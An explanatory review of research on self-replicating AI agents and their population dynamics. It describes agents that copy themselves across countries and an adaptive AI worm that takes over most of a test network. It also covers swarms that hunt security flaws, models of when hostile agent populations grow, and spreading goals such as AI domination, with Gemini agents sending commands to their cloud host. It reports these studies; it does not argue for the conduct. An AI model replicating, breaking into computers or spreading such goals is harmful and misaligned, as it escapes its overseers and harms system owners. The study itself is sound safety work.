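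In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a computer in Canada. It installed a copy in the United States, which installed one in Finland, which installed one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. The demonstration proves that such a chain is possible, but if each step had the 33% success rate in the table, about one chain in 27 would get this far.

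The targets were also unusually easy. Each had a single simple weakness, no defences and powerful enough GPUs. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find such a computer. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to self-replication, because few computers reachable over the internet have suitable GPUs.

### A week on a test network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent could spread if it had many targets. They built an isolated network of 33 simulated computers that resembled a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and gave each at least one known type of weakness. Then they released one agent, which used a freely available model that fits on a single GPU, and let it run for seven days without human help. They repeated the experiment 15 times.

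An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. Guan's agents worked out an attack for each computer they found. On average, they gained administrator control of 23.1 of the 33 computers and installed running copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The copies made more copies, for five generations on average and seven in the two longest chains. Since an agent could have altered its own records, the researchers also checked the computers directly.

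The agents succeeded through persistence more than skill. Only 44% of their attempts to take control of a computer worked, but when one agent failed, others could try again. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 82% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because some computers were harder to break into than others, and the agents never took control of a few of them.

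Three additional computers had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. When the agents could look up published information about these weaknesses, they gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The researchers had done some of the hardest work in advance. The model often made mistakes when installing a copy, so they wrote tools that handled most of the process. With these tools, the agents installed a copy on 88% of the computers they controlled. The researchers also designed the system through which the agents shared information and divided up targets. The agents both copied themselves and coordinated, but their coordination was mostly planned, so it was not emergent.

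In the main experiment, the agents copied their own program but not the language model, which ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. This saved hardware, but it also meant that a new copy could act without first getting a model working. Guan's team tested that step separately, and the agents installed a working copy with its own model in 22 of 32 attempts.

### What the tests left out

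Guan's network had no software to detect intruders and no staff to disconnect infected computers. Every computer was vulnerable and could reach all the others. Well-run companies divide their networks into sections to limit which computers can reach each other. If only a tenth of the computers had been vulnerable, an agent with the same success rate would have ended up on about two of the 33, even if it had no trouble finding the vulnerable ones.

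The agents were also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, which would have given defenders time to notice. But the researchers deliberately did nothing to make the agents hard to detect, though a criminal might. Guan and colleagues argue that the missing defences do not affect their main finding that an AI agent can keep spreading by using the computers it takes over. That is reasonable, but the figure of 20.4 computers applies only to a network as vulnerable as theirs.

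Agents might not have to break into computers if they could pay for them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that rent servers to run copies of themselves. A person starts the first one, and the rest are supposed to cover their costs from what they earn. So far the programs have run only on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. They would need customers to succeed, and the server companies could still cut them off.

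Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their review covers only models from before mid-2025. The experiments by Air and Guan have since shown that agents can copy themselves onto poorly protected computers, and that the copies can do the same. How well they would do against real defences remains unclear. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Releasing a self-copying agent on the internet to see how far it spreads would be one such test.

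## When linking many units makes a group more capable

A group of copies may have no abilities that a single copy lacks. Roboticists and AI researchers have tested what linking the members adds. The roboticists used machines that cannot individually travel far with any precision, while the AI agents in recent experiments can each write software unaided.

### Robots that form shapes and lay bricks

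In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard programmed 1,024 small robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes on a flat surface. A Kilobot slides along by vibrating and exchanges infrared messages with robots up to 10 centimetres away, about three times its own width. It estimates a sender's distance from the signal's strength but cannot sense the sender's direction.

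All the robots ran the same program and carried the same picture of the target shape. The researchers placed four "seed" robots next to a tightly packed crowd to mark where the shape should form. The other robots followed these local rules:

1. Count your steps from the seeds by adding one to the lowest count among your neighbours.
2. If you are on the outer edge of the crowd, move along the edge until you reach the seeds.
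3. Calculate your position from your distances to at least three stationary robots that already have theirs.
4. Once inside the shape, stop if you are about to leave it again or if the stationary robot next to you has the same count.

The full swarm filled the shape layer by layer in about 12 hours. A lone Kilobot could not have calculated its position, because it needs three neighbours for that. Neighbours also help a Kilobot detect a jammed motor, which it has no sensor for. If its distances to them stay the same when they should be changing, it can restart the motor. Among a thousand robots running for hours, some motors were bound to jam, and one stuck robot could have blocked all those behind it.

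Nagpal also worked on robots modelled on termites, known as TERMES. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, built three climbing robots that coordinate by stigmergy, since each one responds to the bricks that the others have laid. Before work starts, a separate program turns a picture of the building into a map. The map gives the final height of every stack of bricks and a one-way arrow between each pair of neighbouring squares. A robot carrying a brick climbs onto the structure at a fixed starting point and follows the arrows. It may add its brick to a square if

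- the stack there is still below its final height,
- every square with an arrow leading into this one is higher or already finished, and
- every square that this one leads to is level with it, unless the plan calls for a drop or rise of more than one brick between them.

The robots can climb only one brick at a time, and these rules keep them from building a step that blocks their own route. Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots, even one, will complete the building if they follow the rules and a valid map exists. A single TERMES robot would build the same castle more slowly, so adding robots speeds up the work but gives the group no new ability.

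People chose the target in both projects. In National Geographic's *a swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, Rubenstein contrasted this with fire ants, which form a bridge when they reach water although nobody has given them a picture of one. He said roboticists do not really understand how to achieve this. Emergent behaviour among the Kilobots was mostly a nuisance. Queues formed behind slow robots, and passing robots knocked others out of place, which left jagged edges that caused more collisions.

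### Three sources of gain

AI agents can achieve more as a group through parallel work, specialisation and shared discoveries. Agents working in parallel do separate parts of a job or make separate attempts at the whole job. Agents that specialise stick to one part and get better at it, or at least waste less time switching between tasks. When agents share discoveries, one agent's success or failure saves the others from repeating the search.

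Agents can work in parallel without communicating, as long as someone collects the results. A fair test of linking therefore compares a team of linked agents with the same number of separate ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using 12 long tasks such as speeding up software and writing proofs that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could have its solutions scored automatically. Agents in a team could also read and post on a shared forum, but had no manager or assigned roles.

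On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 out of 100 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten linked agents scored 79.0. Making ten attempts therefore raised the score by 17 points, and linking the agents raised it by about another 10. The team beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

Separate attempts help because their scores vary. Suppose that five attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 5.4, but the better of two attempts picked at random scores 7.1 on average, and the best of all five scores 9. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

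μ + σa(N)

where a(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N) when N is large. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred, so the last ninety attempts add less than the first ten. Somebody also has to be able to recognise the best attempt, which is easy with an automatic scorer and often hard without one.

The agents shared discoveries on a forum, where they marked their reports with tags such as WIN and FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

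### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

The search for security flaws in software is easy to divide among agents, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file does not spoil another agent's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents searching 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, the same instructions as the others, and access to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

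With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws while generating about 27 million tokens, or fragments of text. Agents running the same model in the usual way, each searching an assigned part of the code separately, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token.

Much of this difference came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had restricted the separate agents to each project's core code, while the swarm could search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core.

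| Method | Flaws found | Tokens (millions) | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, core code | 21 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Swarm, all code | 266 | 27 | 9.9 |
| Swarm, counting only flaws in core code | about 133 | 27 | about 4.9 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code. This is reasonable because the separate agents found only 21 flaws and could easily have found 15 or 27 by chance. However, the last row of the table counts all the swarm's tokens, including those it spent outside the core, so the swarm probably searched the core more efficiently than that row shows.

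The experiment cannot show how much the forum contributed, because none of the separate agents were free to search wherever they liked. The swarm's agents did build their own tools, specialise in particular kinds of flaw and keep finding flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and the separate agents found nine that the much larger swarm missed. Anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible would do well to use both methods.

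### From one agent to 1,024

In the largest of these experiments, agents were given a finished program that they could run but not read, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the five hardest tasks from a collection of 200. Every agent ran the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, and received the same instructions except for its name. Each group had six hours and no internet access.

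Nobody assigned the work. An agent announced which part it would take, wrote the code, compared its program with the original, merged its changes into the shared version and posted a short note on what it had done. Agents also posted facts they had confirmed and approaches that had failed.

On average, the program written by one agent passed 19.3% of the hidden tests. Eight agents reached 20.7%, 32 reached 26.5% and 128 reached 28.8%. Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents on only one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc. On that task, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%. The first 127 additional agents added 17 percentage points, and the next 896 added about four.

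Larger groups also made faster progress. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while eight agents needed an hour and a half and a single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. However, each additional agent uses more computing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in teams building web applications, the total number of tokens used rose with team size, while the number used per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose in larger teams.

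Specialisation increased with group size. In groups of 128, agents began to choose reviewers based on the reviewers' previous work. In the group of 1,024, several agents spent their time merging other agents' code, and an agent with finished work would contact several of them and give the work to the first to respond. Zhan and colleagues call this cooperation entirely self-organised. The agents did develop these roles themselves, but their instructions told every agent to announce, check and merge its work. The examples come from selected records, so it is unclear how common such specialisation was.

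Other groups stopped improving much earlier. Wang and colleagues tested teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four. Taking the best result from ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. It also beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average across all 12. One task was to translate a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The best of the ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100 on it, and the best of the 100 separate agents scored 19.0.

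Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to copying. Adopting a teammate's best solution helps a small team, but it leads a large team to explore a single approach, while ten separate teams would preserve ten. The evidence for the decline is fairly thin, because they ran each large team size only one to five times per task. The forum's index in the largest teams also listed only new and unread posts, so agents may simply have lost track of older discoveries.

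The agents rebuilding pandoc may have kept improving because of the kind of task they were given. A large program has thousands of features, and each one an agent gets right adds to the total, whereas only the single best solution counted on the tasks that Wang and colleagues used. The later gains on pandoc were still small, as in earlier work. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) linked more than a thousand agents and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off.

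None of these experiments establishes how quickly a group of hostile agents would become more capable as it grew. Crawley and Tanaka's critical population size depends on such gains, but they found little public evidence on how success at hacking changes with group size. The hacking tests they found do not measure whether a group can recruit or install new members.

### Tasks where teams did worse

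In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams of up to four agents about the same total computing budget. For the agents rebuilding pandoc, the total was not fixed, because each additional agent brought its own budget. Under a fixed budget, every message between agents uses computing that could have gone into the task.

Across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using a team made almost no difference on average (−0.3%), but results varied widely. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% on average, while a team with a manager scored 63%, a relative improvement of 81%. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. The manager then combined their findings.

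In a planning task in the game Minecraft, agents had to craft objects in a series of steps, each depending on the one before. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 28% to 35% for teams whose members communicated. In one example, a team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the recipe took one quick search to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Teams whose members worked separately did worst, at 17%, but their answers were joined without anyone choosing the best, so they had little chance of benefiting from several attempts.

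Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This estimate is rough, because their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. The general idea is plausible, since an agent that already does well leaves a team little to improve. Wang and colleagues likewise found that when they switched to a stronger model, using a team helped less on the tasks that were easy for that model.

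Whether a manager helps also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned all the work, teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks compared. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

Agents find it harder to work together when their contributions depend on each other. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms could form their own teams, some had prescribed roles, and others had an agent as chief executive. The structure made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible controls and speeds that people could not play at.

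The models failed to cooperate in different ways. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many of them. As swarms grew, a smaller share of changes reached the finished game. In the swarms of 80, agents running these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their work.

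The agents rebuilding pandoc could check each piece of work against the original program. This gave them a big advantage over the game builders, who had no such check for whether a game was fun.

Groups can also fail to use information that their members have. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 reached a correct majority in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. Four agents voting at random would reach a correct majority 31% of the time.

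Human groups make the same mistake. People tend to discuss what everybody already knows and drop an unusual fact once most of the group agrees. Capable members did not guarantee a capable group, as was also true of the people who moved a T-shaped load through a maze. But better models did help, so this weakness may shrink.

### Why a thousand opinions may count as ten

Averaging many agents' answers to the same question helps if their errors differ. If a thousand people measure a room with tape measures from the same faulty batch, averaging their results removes their individual slips but not the fault in the tapes. Similarly, averaging the answers of copies of a model doesn't remove errors that come from their shared training.

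A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys in 1965 shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of n estimates has an error with variance σ² (a measure of its typical size) and that any two errors have correlation ρ. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average is then

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

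m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents the group has. Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured values between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. At 0.53, even a million answers would count as fewer than two independent ones.

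Discussion can further reduce the variety of agents' answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On difficult arithmetic problems, agents that debated gave answers less varied than those of two independent agents, while agents that only reconsidered their own answers matched the variety of about six. On a hard multiple-choice test, 30 debating agents produced no more variety than one, but the debate itself removed little because they had agreed almost completely before it began.

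Agreement is harmless when the agents are right, and many agents in these debates switched from wrong answers to correct ones. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found that accuracy rose by up to 18 percentage points when agents reconsidered their answers without debating, and that accuracy with debate differed from this by no more than three points. Most of the benefit credited to debate seems to come from reconsidering the question.

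In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), mixing different models was the only tested change that clearly raised the limit on independent opinions. Mixing may help less in future, because research cited in the paper shows that different models also make related errors, and that the errors of more capable models are more closely related.

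Copies can make the same choice even when almost anything would do. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". Independent programmers would rarely agree this often. In another test, agents that could talk to each other were free to build anything impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program.

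A duplicate name is easy to fix, but the tendency behind it can also lead every agent to make the same mistake. In another Anthropic experiment, it contributed to agents flooding a shared job queue with requests. Giving agents different circumstances helps. Zhan and colleagues started theirs 30 seconds apart for the first hour so that fewer would try to take on the same work.

The formula applies to averages and, with some adjustments, to votes. It does not limit a search in which a reliable check can confirm a single success. If one agent in 1,000 finds a security flaw and the check confirms it, the group has found it, even if the other 999 missed it. Correlated errors still waste effort in such a search because many agents look in the same places.

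### Which tasks reward numbers

Large numbers of agents help most when the work divides into parts that need little coordination and an outside test determines which results to keep. Finding security flaws is work of this kind. So is breaking into computers, because a network has many targets and each attack either gains access or fails. Wang and colleagues tested agents on a browser-hacking task scored from 0 to 16, and the agents averaged 3.75 alone and 5.40 in teams of ten. Adding agents helps much less when the work is a long chain of dependent steps or requires a judgement that nobody can check.

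Şahin measures an agent's simplicity against its task. By that standard even GPT-5.6-sol is simple, since one agent working alone failed two thirds of pandoc's tests. But that agent passed the other third, whereas a single Kilobot cannot form any part of a shape. The large group of agents did more of what its members could already do, and its new abilities were mainly in how it organised the work.

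These agents also rely less on local rules than ants and Kilobots do, because they can all use a shared message board, but the biggest difference is that they can change how they cooperate. After some failed merges on pandoc, agents in the group of 128 agreed on and used a new procedure for checking and merging each other's code. Werfel and colleagues could prove that their robots would finish a building because every robot follows the same fixed rules, but nobody can offer a similar proof for agents that renegotiate their rules as they work.

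## How populations of copies grow and evolve

Larger groups of agents tend to be better at breaking into computers, and agents that take over computers can use them to run more agents. A population might therefore speed up its own growth. Crawley and Tanaka show mathematically how such a population could shrink at one size and grow at another, even if its agents stay the same. Over longer periods, the agents and the ideas they pass to each other might also evolve.

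### Growth without cooperation

Suppose that the agents work separately and that each one tries, once per round, to add new agents to the population. Let N be the number of agents, q the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ (mu) the fraction of existing agents that the population loses in a round. On average the population gains κqN agents and loses μN, so

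change in N per round = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ, where κ is the number of agents each success adds, q is the chance that an agent succeeds in a given round, and μ is the fraction of agents lost per round. If κ is 2 and μ is 10%, q has to be more than 5%. If q is only 4%, 100 agents would add 8 and lose 10, and 10,000 agents would add 800 and lose 1,000. Both populations shrink by 2% per round, because the growth rate doesn't depend on population size.

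### A critical population size

Now suppose that the agents make one joint attempt per round, and that its chance of success, p(N), rises with their number. A success adds κ agents for every existing member. The equation becomes

change in N per round = N[κp(N) − μ]

and the population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

To work out how p depends on N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper multiplies the number of paths by a constant, and they assume that it also solves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. Twice as many agents can explore twice as many paths, but this takes them only slightly deeper. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, then

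p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

The exponent β (beta), which they call the collaboration gain, determines how much each doubling of the group helps. With β = 0.035, a doubling removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N₀ [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and the population needs a success rate of 20% to hold steady, so the failure rate has to fall from 90% to 80%. With a gain of 0.035, this takes 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents, which is almost five doublings.

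The next table follows the example with a 10% loss per round and half an agent added per member after a success, which together give the required 20%.

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected additions per round | Expected losses per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 |
| 2,000 | 24% | 240 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would correctly find that the population shrinks, but it would be wrong to conclude that a population of 2,000 would shrink too.

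### The Allee effect

Ecologists have known about such thresholds for decades. In 1932 Warder Clyde Allee and his colleague Bowen reported that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when animals do better in a larger population. The effect is weak if a small population still grows, only more slowly, and strong if a population below a certain size shrinks, for instance because its members are too scattered to find mates.

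Crawley and Tanaka's cooperating agents show a strong Allee effect, while agents that work separately show none. A strong effect helps defenders, because they don't have to find every agent. In the example, a population of 600 agents would tend to die out if somebody switched off 200 of them and the rest could not quickly recover.

### How much the threshold moves

The threshold of 463 agents is very sensitive to its inputs because the collaboration gain is in the exponent. Doubling the gain to 0.07 lowers the threshold to about 86 agents, and raising the required success rate from 20% to 25% increases it to about 2,900.

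Measurements are still too limited to locate the threshold for any real population. OpenAI published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results and found gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example above, which uses numbers they chose for illustration, that range would put the threshold anywhere from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. On a test of difficult web searches, the gains were higher, at 0.11 to 0.33. Each fit rests on only three data points, from a task other than adding agents.

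Several of their assumptions also affect whether a threshold exists, including the assumption that resources never run out. The worm that Guan and colleagues released had only 33 computers to infect, and few computers on the internet can run a large model. As agents use up the easy targets, each success would add fewer members, and growth would eventually stop. This limits the size of the population, but it would not prevent rapid growth before the limit is reached.

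The assumption that the population loses the same fraction of its members at every size is harder to defend. A thousand agents leave more traces than ten, and one discovery can lead investigators to the rest. If the loss in the example rose from 10% to 12.5%, the required success rate would be 25%, as in the case with a threshold of about 2,900. If the fraction lost rose quickly enough with size, the population would shrink at every size. Crawley and Tanaka mention that larger groups may be easier to detect, but leave this out of their calculations.

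The most important assumption is that a success adds agents in proportion to the existing population. This is reasonable if the agents discover a flaw in widely used software, because each of them can then use it on a different computer. But if they break into a single company that has room for eight more agents, the gain is the same however many took part in the attack. A population of 463 would then gain an expected 1.6 agents per round and lose 46. A larger population would shrink faster, and there would be no critical size above which it grows.

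Useful work might also grow more slowly than the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka calculated three cases using the numbers from their example. If agents partly duplicate each other's work, the threshold rises to about 1,700. If a bottleneck such as a shared message channel limits their total work, the threshold is about 550, but no population would grow if the collaboration gain were slightly lower. If crowding reduces the work done, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

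Finally, the equation describes an average, which a few lucky populations can raise. At 463 agents, four out of five joint attempts fail, so over five rounds a typical population shrinks by 10% four times and grows by 40% once, which leaves about 425 agents. For a typical population to grow, the success rate in the example would have to exceed about 24%, which corresponds to roughly 1,900 agents.

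### Variation, inheritance and selection

Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agents fixed as the population grows. Natural selection could change the mix over many rounds of copying. This requires that agents differ, that copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many copies an agent leaves. Small advantages are enough to change the mix. If one agent in a thousand increases its numbers 10% faster per round than the rest, its descendants will outnumber the others after 73 rounds.

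In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described the classic software demonstration of evolution among copies. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. The simulation introduced random errors and removed mostly older programs when the memory filled up. Before long, programs of only 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the code for copying and could reproduce only by using a neighbour's, so Ray called them parasites. They could multiply quickly because they were short.

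Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by programs that captured the parasites' processor time, used it to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs could reproduce only when close to others of their kind, and cheats of just 27 instructions soon exploited that cooperation. Ray wrote none of these later programs, but he had built a world in which any program could run its neighbours' code, which made parasitism easy.

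Tierra started with a working replicator. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that one can also arise from random code. They created more than 130,000 short random strings, repeatedly joined two of them, ran the pair as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs emerged within 16,000 rounds and usually took over. Random mutations weren't needed, because the strings altered each other. But the programming language included simple instructions for copying bytes, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often replicators would arise on an ordinary computer.

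### When selection favours groups

Cheats threaten any group whose members evolve, because a member that benefits from cooperation without contributing leaves more copies than its neighbours. Selection can still favour cooperation if groups with more cooperators grow faster.

Suppose that each cheat leaves 1 + 2p copies, where p is the fraction of cooperators in its group, and that cooperating reduces this number by 0.2 for each cooperator in the same group. One group starts with 90 cooperators and 10 cheats, and the other starts with 10 cooperators and 90 cheats.

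| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and cheats before | 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 | 100 and 100 |
| Cooperators and cheats after | 234 and 28 | 10 and 108 | 244 and 136 |
| Cooperators' share before | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Cooperators' share after | 89% | 8% | 64% |

Cheats increase their share within each group but lose share overall, because the cooperative group grows much more. If both groups had started with equal numbers of cheats and cooperators, the cooperators' share would have fallen to 47%. If the same two groups carried on, cheats would slowly take over both. Cooperation persists if new groups keep forming with different mixes of the two.

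Snowflake yeast shows how selection can build such groups. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported growing ten populations of single-celled yeast in shaken tubes. Every day they let the tubes settle and kept only the yeast that sank fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days all ten populations were dominated by snowflake-shaped clusters, whose cells stayed attached after dividing. When the experiment continued, some lines produced clusters about 20,000 times larger after 600 rounds, visible to the naked eye.

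Cheats have little opportunity in a snowflake because its cells are close relatives. A new cluster starts when a branch breaks off, so a mutant's descendants soon end up in clusters of their own, without cooperative cells to exploit. Ratcliff's team also found that more cells died in clusters from lines that had evolved for longer. They suggested that these deaths helped the clusters split into more offspring, which would benefit the cluster at the expense of the cells that died.

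Biologists call it a "major transition" when groups become individuals in their own right. The central criterion, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), is that the former individuals become parts of a whole and can no longer reproduce independently. The cells in an animal's body meet this criterion. Yeast cells in snowflake-shaped clusters meet it only partly, since a mutation can return them to living alone. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes major transitions that only change how living things store and pass on information from those that also create a new, higher-level unit on which selection can act.

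Self-copying AI agents do not meet this criterion, because each can still make copies without the rest of the group, and nobody has shown a swarm producing daughter swarms that inherit its ways of working. People can still select between groups by reusing the teams that worked best. Copies of one model share the same weights, much as the cells in a snowflake yeast cluster share the same genes, so a tendency to cheat would have to come from something else that agents pass on, such as altered instructions.

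### Breeding and feral evolution

Szathmáry, who developed the idea of major transitions with John Maynard Smith, now thinks AI could bring about another. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces the abstract of a paper he published in April 2026 with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide which systems are good and control which reproduce, as they do with dogs or wheat. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, the environment determines which systems leave copies.

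AI could evolve faster than organisms because an agent could write what it has learned into its copy's instructions, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit what it has learned. Evolvable AI could also improve itself by design instead of relying on useful random mutations, according to a press release on the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite the experiments in which AI systems copied themselves and broke into other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that they make an ecosystem scenario possible. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying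 protection against irreversible damage.

Boudry has the better case on timing. The experiments show that agents can copy themselves, in a few cases over several generations, but none shows that agents inherit differences that make them spread faster. In Air and colleagues' tests, a Claude agent did not even pass on its own model. The precautionary principle is a reason to prepare for uncontrolled evolution, whether or not it is near. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. Such criteria would also help settle this disagreement.

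Müller and colleagues argue that people who breed AI systems can select them only by how they behave in tests, and tests are bad at revealing rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. A breeder could therefore select a dangerous system many times without knowing it.

### Ideas that spread while the agents stay the same

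If agents read a text and pass it on, the text can spread through the population without anyone copying an agent. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated an early version of this with a malicious instruction that replicated from one AI agent to the next like a computer virus.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and then urge on others. The researchers first selected ideas for their ability to spread, so the results show what is possible more than what is likely to happen by accident. In one experiment, an agent with such an idea joined five others working on a software project. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale conservation and started writing code to translate whale sounds.

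Harmful ideas spread less easily. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted it abandoned their work and often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not. They rarely went much further, sending commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials. Ideas also spread less easily when the first agent could reach the team only through a go-between.

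A second experiment tested longer chains, in which agents met in pairs and afterward remembered only what they had saved in files. If an idea passes to a new agent with probability p at each meeting, it spreads exponentially when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents. The team selected four ideas that prompted agents to do something specific, such as create an advertisement. For these, p was roughly one half, so each carrier would need to meet more than about two new agents. Carriers passed on an idea 55% of the time when they had saved it among their own standing instructions, compared with 17% when it was in another file.

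Some broader ideas changed as agents passed them on. After several handovers, a call for AI rights lost its political content and became a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind. A message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the Linux operating system. The altered versions spread as well as the originals. Selection favours whatever gets passed on, which may not be what the author intended. Ideas that agents copied word for word were more stable.

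The defences worked surprisingly well. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues could not overcome it even by selecting for ideas that might get past it. Warned agents often persuaded agents that carried an idea to delete it. Agents with a job to do were also less likely to spread ideas, mainly because they got distracted and forgot. In an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, no idea spread well without help from ordinary malicious software, and the researchers found no very successful case on the real site.

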